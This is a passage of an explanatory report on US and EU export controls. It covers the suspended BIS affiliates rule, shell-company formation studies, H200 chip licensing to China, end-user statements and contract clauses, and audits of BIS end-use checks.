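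The last two rows show the gap. The rule counts ownership but not control, so a listed company can keep 49% of a buyer and appoint its directors without triggering the automatic restrictions. BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake or an overlapping board as a red flag, and it can still add any such company to the Entity List by name. It also asked for comments on a lower threshold, which would cover more companies, but a listed owner could stay just under that too. A test based on control would be harder to evade but much harder for a distributor to apply, because public records sometimes list shareholdings and usually omit private agreements about who gives the orders.

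The rule also covers only foreign companies, so a US subsidiary of a listed company is outside it. It does not count owners that are on the Unverified List, under denial orders, or connected to the Entity List only through a listed address. A firm that registers companies may have thousands of unrelated clients at one address, and BIS reasoned that a subsidiary at another address may not present the same risk.

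The affiliates rule's largest change for sellers is that they have "an affirmative responsibility to know the ownership" of the foreign companies in a transaction, and can't wait for a red flag before asking. An exporter is liable even if it didn't know who the owners were. If it knows that a listed party owns part of the buyer but can't find out how much, it has to get a license or find an exception that applies. BIS conceded that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer be complete, and pointed exporters to companies that sell ownership data.

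BIS expected the rule to add about 245 license applications a year, under 1% of the number it processed in 2025. The agency gave no figure for sales that exporters would abandon, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many buyers the rule would reach.

### The suspension and Red Flag 29

The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce between the United States and China. Bloomberg Law's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) described the delay as one of the Trump administration's key concessions. In return, China suspended its new restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. When the two governments extended the truce in the fall of 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. OFAC's 50% rule was not part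 of the truce and still applies to companies whose owners are under its blocking sanctions.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether Red Flag 29, part of the rule, survived the suspension. It requires a seller who knows of a listed owner to determine the percentage owned or get a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that this duty continues "regardless of the suspension".

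Red Flag 29 is not in force. BIS created it by amending a supplement to Part 732 of the regulations, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) stays the affiliates rule's amendments to five parts, including Part 732. The same document describes the suspension as covering "all changes" that the rule made. A note in the official online version of BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* also states that BIS stayed paragraph 29 of the red-flag list, and the 2026 extension covers the same five parts.

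The doubt probably began with a drafting error. The first suspension refers to twelve numbered instructions, running as high as 29, that would restore the rule in November 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) noted that the affiliates rule has only 17 instructions and that the one creating Red Flag 29 was not among the twelve, and asked whether BIS had made a typing mistake. BIS had described the twelve as instructions in the suspension itself, but the published suspension does not contain them. The references look like leftovers from a draft that removed each provision and restored it a year later. The online regulations add to the confusion because they still print the text of Red Flag 29, with the note about the stay underneath.

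The suspension has removed, for now, the license requirement that came from ownership alone, but a listed owner still matters. BIS describes its red flags as examples, and a seller who learns that a listed company owns most of a buyer has good reason to ask whether the goods will end up with the owner. If the seller is then aware of a high probability that they will, it can't ship without a license.

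### How easily owners hide

An ownership rule works only if a seller can find out who the owners are. A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever names are on its papers. International standards against money laundering require countries to make sure that officials can find this person. In most places, corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients, are responsible for identifying the owner because they can ask for a passport.

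The best evidence on whether company formation providers ask customers for identification comes from Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games*. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers posed by email as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to form a company and keep their affairs confidential. They sent 7,466 requests to 3,773 providers in 182 countries and recorded which identity documents each provider asked for. Some emails came from an ordinary customer, some came from a customer who looked like a corrupt official or a financier of terrorism, and some mentioned the international rules or offered extra money to avoid them. The researchers assigned these versions at random, so differences in the replies can be attributed to the wording.

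Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. Providers were less likely to answer a customer who looked corrupt, but those who answered were also less likely to demand certified documents. Reminding providers of the rules did not make them more likely to comply overall, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified identification.

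Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) reported the same ranking across 176 countries in *Anonymous shell companies*, and found that providers in tax havens did respond to emails that invoked international law. A Delaware address may therefore be a greater risk to a seller than a Cayman Islands address.

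The researchers also calculated how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of a company without identification. The figure is one divided by the share of approaches that produce such an offer, so a 5% share gives 20. In the first round it was more than 25 in offshore centers, about 12 in developing countries and about 10 in rich ones. American providers rarely answered, but of the 660 that did, 274 asked for no documents.

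*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a second round of about 5,400 requests from 2020 and 2021. The share of approaches that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, so the average number of providers someone had to approach to get such an offer fell from 11 to 10. The sample of providers had changed, and the researchers considered the difference too small to give much weight, but a decade of stricter laws had produced no visible improvement.

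The same paper compares the first-round results with an index of each country's written laws. The two are related, but the laws account for only about 17% of the variation in how providers behaved. The United States was the most important exception, with much weaker practice than its laws would suggest.

These experiments are limited evidence about export fronts. A provider that offered a company without documents by email might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale. About three in five emails got no answer, and some of those providers may have been cautious. The experiments also did not measure how many buyers of dual-use goods use such companies. They do show that a buyer who wants an untraceable company can get one with a modest amount of searching. Even when a provider has a copy of the owner's passport on file, a distributor in Texas can't see it.

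### Ownership registers

With a government register of beneficial owners, the seller would not have to depend on the provider. Findley and colleagues found that the early public registers were weak because owners had to declare themselves but did not have to prove who they were. For example, the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Britain began requiring identity checks for directors and owners in November 2025.

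The United States passed its own law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. It required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but the database was closed to the public, so exporters could not use it to look up customers. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to report.

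The European Union required member states to give the public access to their registers of companies' beneficial owners until November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement because it violated privacy rights. A 2024 directive gives access to authorities, firms with anti-money-laundering duties, and people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists. An exporter worried that its goods will be diverted may have to argue that it qualifies.

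These registers cover companies formed or registered in the countries that run them. If the importer in Country B belongs to a holding company in Country C, neither the American nor the European register will normally include either company. The distributor then has to rely on local records, a commercial database or what the importer says.

### A licensed company with an empty office

Sometimes the records are available and the problem is what officials do with them. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China case by case if the sale meets certain security requirements (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The Commerce Department has to review the companies involved for national security risks.

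One company that passed the review was New Matrix, which BIS approved to assemble H200s into servers. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a syndicated New York Times investigation, found little evidence that the company exists. At its listed address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, a reporter found a bare shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not include New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it.

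New Matrix moved its registration to the empty office only in the fall of 2026, after it had its approval, so officials reviewing the application did not have that address to check. At the time, the company was registered at a compound on the outskirts of Beijing where thousands of other companies are registered on paper. It was also new, created around the middle of 2025. Both facts were familiar warning signs.

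Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in Chinese corporate records for companies connected to Wise Road and its founder. BIS put Wise Road, a private equity firm, on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts who studied the records told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road.

New Matrix was not on the Entity List, so a name search would have found nothing. The affiliates rule might not have covered it either, even if it had been in force, because the rule would have required listed parties to own at least half of the company, whereas the investigation established personal and business ties. Someone had to read the records and decide whether the ties were close enough to matter.

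In September, the newspaper had already reported on Maginfra, another recently created company with a license to assemble H200s. Its listed address was a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks, and people who worked on the same floor had never seen anyone use it. Analysts believed Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. The two companies share staff and patents.

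Neither report shows that any chips went to a forbidden user. A registered office can be empty for innocent reasons, and assembly may happen elsewhere. H200 shipments to customers based in China have also been small so far, at less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July.

Still, the reviewers had a much easier task than an exporter with 100,000 customers. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the Times counted around two dozen approved companies, some of them well known, such as Alibaba and Tencent. With so few applicants, false alarms take little work to rule out, and officials could have traced the owners of every unfamiliar company by hand and asked each one where it planned to build the servers.

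## End-user statements and license conditions

Sellers and licensing officials can ask a buyer who will use the goods and where, and they usually want a written answer. If the Texas distributor's 200 converter chips had needed a license for Country B, four kinds of document could have carried promises or warnings about them down the supply chain.

In an end-user statement, the recipient declares who will use the goods, for what and at which address, and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. When the recipient's government issues or endorses the document, exporters commonly call it an end-user certificate. China's Ministry of Commerce, for example, issues one for many licensed American sales worth more than $50,000. For most goods on the Commerce Control List, the exporter prints a destination control statement on the invoice to warn everyone who handles it that the goods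 may go only to the named country and recipient unless US law or the US government allows otherwise. A no-resale clause is a term in the sales contract. BIS attaches license conditions to a license, and the license holder must pass them on in writing to the parties they affect.

| Document | Who signs | Who can verify it | Who can be punished for a breach | After a resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | The end user, sometimes with its government | Officials, or the seller if the end user lets it visit | The signer, for a false statement, and a seller that knew it was false | The new owner has promised nothing |
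| Destination control statement | Nobody, since it is a notice | Officials can check the invoice, but the notice contains no claim about the real user | An exporter that omits it, and anyone who reexports without a required license | The notice goes no further unless the importer copies it |
| No-resale clause | Buyer and seller | The seller, as far as the contract gives it access | The buyer, if the seller enforces the contract | The next buyer must agree to a clause of its own |
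| License condition | The license holder, and sometimes the recipient | BIS | The license holder, and others who break a condition that applies to them | The new owner usually needs fresh permission |

American law still applies to the chips if the importer resells them, but willful conduct is easier to prove against an importer that signed a promise than against a buyer two sales later.

Calling the factory can reveal that an end-user statement was forged, but not that the factory signed it intending to pass the chips on.

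### The EU's compulsory clause

Article 12g of the European Union's main Russia sanctions regulation requires exporters of certain goods to put a "no re-export to Russia" clause in their contracts with buyers outside the Union. In its official answers for exporters, *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024), the European Commission tells them not to sell to a buyer who won't accept the clause.

The duty covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", goods that Western governments consider especially useful to Russia's weapons makers. Integrated circuits are on that list, so a Dutch distributor would need the clause to sell converter chips to Country B even if they were not on any dual-use list. New contracts have needed the clause since March 20, 2024, and older ones since the start of 2025. Sales to 11 partner countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan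 and Switzerland, are exempt. Contracts with foreign public authorities are also exempt, but the exporter must tell its own government about them.

The Commission's model wording is meant to cover resale beyond the first buyer. The buyer promises not to send the goods to Russia, directly or indirectly, and to use its best efforts to stop resellers from doing so. It must also monitor resellers and answer the seller's requests for information within two weeks.

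The clause must contain "adequate remedies", which the Commission says should be strong enough to deter a breach. It suggests termination of the contract and a financial penalty, but its model clause leaves the percentage blank. A 20% penalty on a $1 million order of chips is $200,000. An importer that can resell the chips in Russia for twice what it paid makes $1 million, so it would accept the penalty even if it were certain to pay. Termination would not deter a company formed to place a single order.

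The model clause may also fail in court. The German advisory firm Baker Tilly advises against copying it into contracts under German law, partly because the amount of the penalty is unclear. A German court could strike the clause out as an invalid standard term. The exporter would then have no ban on reexport in its contract and might face a fine for breaching Article 12g.

There is little evidence that anyone enforces the clause. Exporters must be able to show it to their national authority on request, and must report any breach as soon as they learn of it. The Commission describes no routine check of contracts. If a seller did collect a penalty from a buyer, the two companies would normally keep it private.

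Publicly reported enforcement concerns the export bans themselves. Kharon's *Russia sanctions and export controls compliance in 2026* (2026) describes an EU anti-fraud investigation into more than 760 transport vehicles that went to Russia, although their declared importers were in countries such as Georgia and Kazakhstan. It also reports that German police arrested five men in February 2026 in connection with about 16,000 shipments to Russian arms companies. The men allegedly ran a smuggling operation for Russian intelligence, so a contract clause would probably not have deterred them.

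The duty to report a breach depends on what the exporter knows, so it too gives exporters a reason not to ask. B4Ukraine's *EU Technology Trade Sanctions on Russia* found the same problem in the wider EU rules, where legal reviews suggested that many exporters could have avoided triggering their duties even though public information tied their Russian customers to military procurement. The paper recommends lowering the "aware" threshold in the EU's catch-all control. Small firms also make enforcement harder. The sanctions researcher Maria Shagina told a panel covered in Export Compliance Daily's *Smaller firms still surprisingly naive about export compliance obligations, panel says* (2025) that such firms were "much more ill-equipped to understand due diligence".

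### The January 2026 rule on AI chips

License conditions can require much more than a promise not to resell. Under a rule published on January 15, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), BIS reviews AI chip sales to China and Macau case by case, where it previously presumed it would refuse them. A sale qualifies for this review only if the chip falls below two performance limits and the applicant supplies a long certification.

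One limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. AMD's MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The other limit is 6,500 gigabytes a second for data exchanged between the chip and its memory.

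Some conditions protect American buyers. The applicant must show that the exports won't delay US orders or take factory capacity away from them. For each product, the total computing power of the chips sent to China can't exceed half of what US customers have received. If US customers have received a million H200s, at most 500,000 can go to China.

An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. Reexports from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Chips made in Taiwan therefore travel through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

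The remaining conditions concern the recipient:

- The sale can't involve parties on the Entity List, or military, intelligence or weapons users, and none of them may use the chips remotely.
- The applicant must send BIS a description of the recipient's physical security and of its procedures for screening customers.
- If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must list the intended remote users in China, Russia and six other countries, and those whose parent companies are based there.
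- A recipient that rents out computing power may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to users that the license doesn't disclose, unless BIS agrees.

These conditions are broad, but most of what BIS learns about the recipient comes from the recipient itself, through the applicant. The laboratory confirms that the chip is an H200, but it doesn't visit the data center or check who is logging in. The list of remote users describes the customers intended when the applicant compiles it, and those can change within a week. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certification, so the conditions depend heavily on how thoroughly it does so. Officials approved one buyer whose registered office later turned out to be a bare shell.

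### What BIS licensed and what arrived

The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported that Nvidia had a license for a small number of H200s by late February. Many more approvals followed. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved about a quarter of them, which Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) puts at 879,868 chips.

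ByteDance and Tencent were the largest buyers, with approvals for 150,000 chips each across Nvidia and AMD. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the released tables date from May 11 and mark the entries "Approved, not shipped".

Four approved buyers (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. They account for 272,000 of the 879,000 approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The Pentagon's test differs from the EAR's definition of a military end user, so these sales don't by themselves contradict the applicants' certifications. The Pentagon also added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions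 and limited volumes.

The speed of the reviews is a separate worry, because reviewers need time to question the recipient's own description when a license condition relies on it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to hurry approvals.

Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* attributes the slow pace to the Chinese government, which approves each purchase individually and wants most of the chips kept outside the mainland.

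In early November, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting China's permission, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and much less before. That would be only $4,000 per chip, whereas an eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 in China a year earlier, or about $37,500 per chip. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

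A large stockpile would also test the license conditions. The price of an H200 server on China's unofficial market roughly tripled in a year, so anyone holding the chips has a growing incentive to resell them. Three people told CNA that small quantities of H200s had already moved through intermediaries and indirect routes.

On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China. It gave no reason. The sales had made up about 2% of its quarterly revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

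### Validated end users

BIS can also designate a foreign company a validated end user after US agencies vet it, which lets it receive specified goods at specified sites without a license for each shipment. In return, the company must keep records, file reports and let US officials inspect those sites. The exemption is valuable to a chip plant that constantly needs parts and chemicals, because a license usually takes two months.

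Advance vetting suits a large factory, which is hard to fake and whose owner has a lot to lose. But once BIS has approved the site, officials have no new applications to prompt another look when its customers, owners or products change, so they have to rely on the company's reports and their own visits.

Miller & Chevalier report that BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the Validated End-User program at the end of 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix ran two of them, and the third was a former Intel plant in Dalian. BIS called the privilege a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansions or upgrades. The removal weakens the bargain for other companies, because good behavior no longer guarantees that they will keep their status. A version of the status for data centers ended on November 19, 2026, according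 to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### What a signature is worth

A common objection to all these documents is that they bind only honest parties, since a front company that has already lied about its business will sign a no-resale clause too. In the earlier example of an exporter with 100,000 customers, 20 of them fronts, signatures would barely help the exporter identify the fronts. If 99% of honest customers and 95% of fronts agreed to sign, about one in 5,200 signers would be a front, compared with one in 5,000 of all customers.

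Refusals are more informative. Those who refuse include about 1,000 honest customers and one front, so a customer that refuses is five times as likely to be a front as the average customer. Most refusals would still be innocent, perhaps because a buyer's lawyers dislike the penalty.

Signed paperwork is useful mainly because it creates evidence and liability. An importer that signed a statement naming the factory can't easily claim later that it didn't know where the chips were supposed to go. A false statement can itself be an offense, which prosecutors may be able to prove even if they never find the chips. Falsified end-user statements appear in recent enforcement actions by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to Miller & Chevalier. Contract clauses can also produce evidence about the seller. In its guidance, BIS treats a ban on reexport to Russia as a sign of the seller's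 commitment to preventing diversion, and says that duties to monitor and report, or penalties for breach, may further show the seller's intent.

This defense works only if authorities or the seller can reach whoever signed the statement. The director of a new trading company in Country B may have no assets to seize and no plans to visit the United States.

In that case the signed statement may mainly protect the seller, because it is good evidence of what the customer said. A careless distributor could collect signatures for that protection and ask nothing else. The protection is weaker if the seller's file also contains facts that contradict the statement, such as a payment from Country C.

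Even a false statement has to name a factory and an address, and officials can go there.

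## Inspections before and after delivery

BIS calls an official visit to a declared recipient an end-use check. Officials carry out a pre-license check while an application is pending, to find out whether the parties it lists are genuine. They carry out a post-shipment verification after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and how the recipient is using them. Officials can also check on goods that needed no license, so an officer could visit the factory in Country B about the 200 converter chips even though the Texas distributor never applied for a license.

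The Bureau of Industry and Security made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, but only 54 were pre-license checks, roughly one for every 565 license applications it processed in calendar 2025. A visit before approval can stop the goods from leaving, whereas a post-shipment verification happens when they are already abroad, so a bad result mostly affects what the recipient can buy next.

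### From a shipping record to a rating

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, divides an end-use check into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting.

Export compliance specialists at BIS choose what to inspect by searching shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for high-risk goods, users and destinations, guided by priorities that BIS issues each year. BIS refuses licenses for high-risk goods bound for Russia, so the specialists working on Russia look mainly at shipments to other countries that might be sent on to Russia. They search millions of records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". In the converter sale, the shipping record might show a warehouse near the border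 with Country C, but it would not show that a company in Country C had paid.

To schedule a visit, BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, a BIS agent posted to a US embassy or consulate, usually makes the arrangements. Two agents based in the United States cover countries outside the officers' regions. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, a summary of BIS's guide for the public, explains that the company receives a letter naming the transactions and asking for a date. The company therefore knows in advance which goods the officer will ask about.

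The exporter usually doesn't attend the inspection. The officer wants to meet someone who understands the whole business and someone who knows the particular transactions. The officer asks for air waybills, invoices and customs declarations, and expects to see the goods or evidence of what happened to them. US regulations require foreign recipients to let BIS inspect and copy the records they must keep.

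The officer then writes a trip report and recommends a rating. A specialist enters the results in BIS's case database, and a supervisor who wasn't at the site makes the final decision. In the last step, called reporting, the specialist takes whatever action the rating calls for.

| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The recipient is using the goods as the license and the regulations allow | Nothing |
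| Unfavorable | Signs of unauthorized use, diversion or another violation | Put the parties on the watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Put the parties on the watch list and consider nominating them to the Unverified List |

BIS uses its watch list to flag parties to license applications, so that officials review those applications more closely. The list does little about buyers of goods that need no license, because BIS receives no application for those sales.

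The Unverified List is public. Sales to a listed company remain legal, but exporters can't use license exceptions for them. Before shipping the company anything that needs no license, exporters must get a signed statement in which the company confirms its identity, acknowledges the US rules and agrees to future checks. They must also file export data regardless of the shipment's value.

A company can be put on the Unverified List without having done anything wrong. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), checks fail when officers can't find the company at its address, when its government does not cooperate, or when it can't show the goods or document where they went. Diaz Trade Law points out that a customer who moved offices, or whose receptionist mislaid the embassy's letter, can get the same result as one who diverted the goods. The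 firm believes most checks fail because of poor communication, but offers no data.

BIS can add companies in any country to its Unverified List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 18 Entities Added to Unverified List* describes an April 2025 revision that added 18 parties. Finland had the most, with six, followed by China with five, Türkiye with three and Kazakhstan with two. The remaining two were an Italian and a British company. Finland and Kazakhstan border Russia, which may partly explain BIS's attention to them.

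### When a government blocks the visit

A US officer has no police powers in Country B and can't force entry to a factory there. The host government has to allow the visit, and in some countries it also contacts the company and arranges the date. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former US Commerce Department official, said China's Ministry of Commerce routinely "constrained" the checks while she was in government, sometimes giving officers only half a day (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). Half a day may be long enough to find a large machine and read its serial number, but not to trace thousands of small parts through a company's accounts.

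In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for delayed end-use visits. If an officer can't make a visit within 60 days of the request, BIS starts the process of adding the recipient to the Unverified List. If the host government prevents the visit for another 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of adding the recipient to the Entity List. The deadlines come from a policy memorandum, according to JD Supra, so BIS can presumably change them without amending its regulations.

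BIS amended the regulations on the same day so that a government's sustained refusal to cooperate could be grounds for adding a party to the Entity List. It also added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities, and removed nine others after verifying them. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

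The policy can cut off an honest company because of its government's conduct. BIS reasons that it can't rule out diversion at a site it has not seen, whoever is to blame for the missed inspection. The threat also gives a company that depends on American parts a reason to press its own government to let the officers in.

There is some evidence that the policy worked. BIS later took 27 parties off the Unverified List after confirming that they were genuine, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. Post-shipment verifications approved for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. But China also lifted its pandemic restrictions in that period, which would have made visits easier even without the policy.

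The threat depends on BIS's willingness to use the Entity List. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported that BIS had added no companies since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. An interagency committee had approved more than 100 companies for listing, but the administration held them back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Miller & Chevalier also counted no additions in the first half of 2026. A Chinese ministry that delayed a visit during those months had less reason to expect a penalty.

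### The Russia and Belarus audit

In 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general published two audits of end-use checks. The audit on Russia and Belarus ran from November 2023 to December 2025. The auditors found that 676 of the 2,988 checks in BIS's database for fiscal 2022 and 2023 related mainly to those two countries.

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
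| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

The auditors then examined 157 of these checks in detail, made up of all 132 rated unfavorable or unverified and 25 favorable ones they picked by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks, and the supervisors.

Most of the specialists either didn't know about BIS's targeting priorities or didn't mention using them. One searched for shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment or recorded why they had chosen particular shipments. Without such records, nobody can tell whether the 676 checks covered the most suspicious shipments.

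For 111 of the 157 checks, or 71%, the database lacked supporting evidence such as invoices and photographs. When the auditors asked, the specialists found documents for 79 of these but found nothing for seven, not even the officer's trip report. The sample consisted mostly of checks that had gone badly, so the 71% may not hold for checks in general. The missing evidence is still worrying because BIS was most likely to need it in these cases.

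The follow-up was also poor. BIS told the auditors that parties should go on the watch list within days. After the 94 unverified checks, specialists added parties promptly in 26 cases, at least 60 days late in 53, and never in the other 15. Of the late additions, 23 were delayed by more than a year, the longest by 706 days. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead.

Specialists put parties on the Unverified List after only eight of the 94 unverified checks, and admitted that they should have nominated parties in 19 more cases. In one, the supposed recipient in Hong Kong didn't answer the request for a visit and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it. BIS blamed the omission on staff turnover, and the delays with the watch list on the heavy workload after the 2022 sanctions.

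The inspector general had found several of the same weaknesses in 2020, including inconsistent targeting and checks that stayed open for years. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the auditors found that the resulting guides only explained how to enter data.

In its reply, BIS argued that the checks were effective because almost 20% of them (132 of 676, or 19.5%) had a result other than favorable. But officers found signs of a violation in only 38 cases, or 5.6% of all checks, and could not finish the check in the other 94. The specialists had also chosen shipments that looked risky to them. The results therefore show that visits can turn up bad or doubtful recipients, but they can't be used to estimate how common diversion is.

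BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It rejected a cost study of automated targeting tools because it was already working on such tools, and the auditors accepted that reason. It also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying an arbitrary number would push staff to rush visits to meet it. The auditors replied that BIS already sets annual targets for checks. They had asked for an estimate of need, which BIS could make without turning it into a quota.

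### The China and Hong Kong audit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined what happened to all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. The audit ran from July 2024 to February 2026.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications | Exports per verification |
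|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |
| All five | 9,349,553 | 642 | about 14,600 |

Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in the database. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million, so the number of visits was at most 619. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists had not rated them or sent them to a supervisor, although BIS guidance requires this within five or ten days. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more.

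Because these files were still open, specialists hadn't put the Chinese parties on the watch list in 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, and they hadn't opened an investigative lead in five cases. A company that had failed a visit could therefore have applied for another license without the extra screening. BIS managers learned of the overdue checks only from the auditors. A supervisor said the database can't send reminders, so staff have to look through the files one at a time.

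BIS agreed to both recommendations, which call for routine monitoring by supervisors and regular reports to the head of export enforcement. It disputed the overall finding that it had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China, because end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, and it attributed the weaknesses to the previous administration. BIS has a fair point about the wording of the finding, since the auditors had not assessed its investigations or penalties. The auditors answered that the checks are its main way to verify that exported goods have not gone elsewhere, and the evidence on that narrower point is strong.

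### The odds of a visit

If BIS had chosen shipments at random, the chance that it would select any one export to China or Hong Kong was

*p* = 642 ÷ 9,349,553 ≈ 0.0069%.

For a company that receives *n* shipments, the chance of at least one check is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Over 100 shipments, the chance of at least one check is about 0.7%. But BIS tries to select suspicious shipments. If its targeting makes each of the company's shipments 100 times more likely to be checked, *p* rises to about 0.69% and the chance of at least one check rises to about 50%.

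| Shipments received | Random selection | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 6.7% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | 99.9% |

The formula treats shipments as independent, but one visit may cover several shipments, and a company that has been checked once is probably more likely to be checked again.

The table shows why visits are a greater risk for a regular importer than for a company set up to place one order. The earlier calculation of a distributor's incentives assumed a 30% chance of detection. With hundredfold targeting, a single shipment has a 0.7% chance of a visit, so almost all of that 30% would have to come from other sources, such as tips, intelligence or bank records.

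A fixed number of checks also limits targeting. BIS can make a check 100 times more likely for at most 1% of exports, about 93,500 shipments over the five years, and only by checking none of the other 99%. To make a check 1,000 times more likely, specialists would have to narrow the field to about 9,350 shipments. A concealed recipient will usually try to make its orders look like the ones that specialists ignore.

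The raw rate makes coverage look worse than it is, because the 9.35 million exports include goods that don't need export controls. BIS made this objection in its reply to the Russia audit, saying that it has no jurisdiction over many exports and that others, such as farm products, pose too little risk to justify a visit. If only 1% of the exports to China and Hong Kong were of any concern, and every check went to one of them, each would have the odds in the "100 times likelier" column. The inspector general usually says that BIS checks "less than 1 percent" of exports, which is accurate but uninformative, since the share is less than a hundredth of 1%.

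A visit also has to uncover the diversion. If only half of the visits to a diverting company uncovered it, the chance of catching the company over 100 targeted shipments would fall from 50% to about 29%.

### What an officer can see

An officer who visits the scanner factory and finds 200 converter chips in a storeroom can confirm that the factory exists, builds scanners and has 200 chips of the right type. But the chips could leave the next morning, and they might not be the ones from Texas if the factory buys the same model elsewhere and neither the box nor the chip has a serial number.

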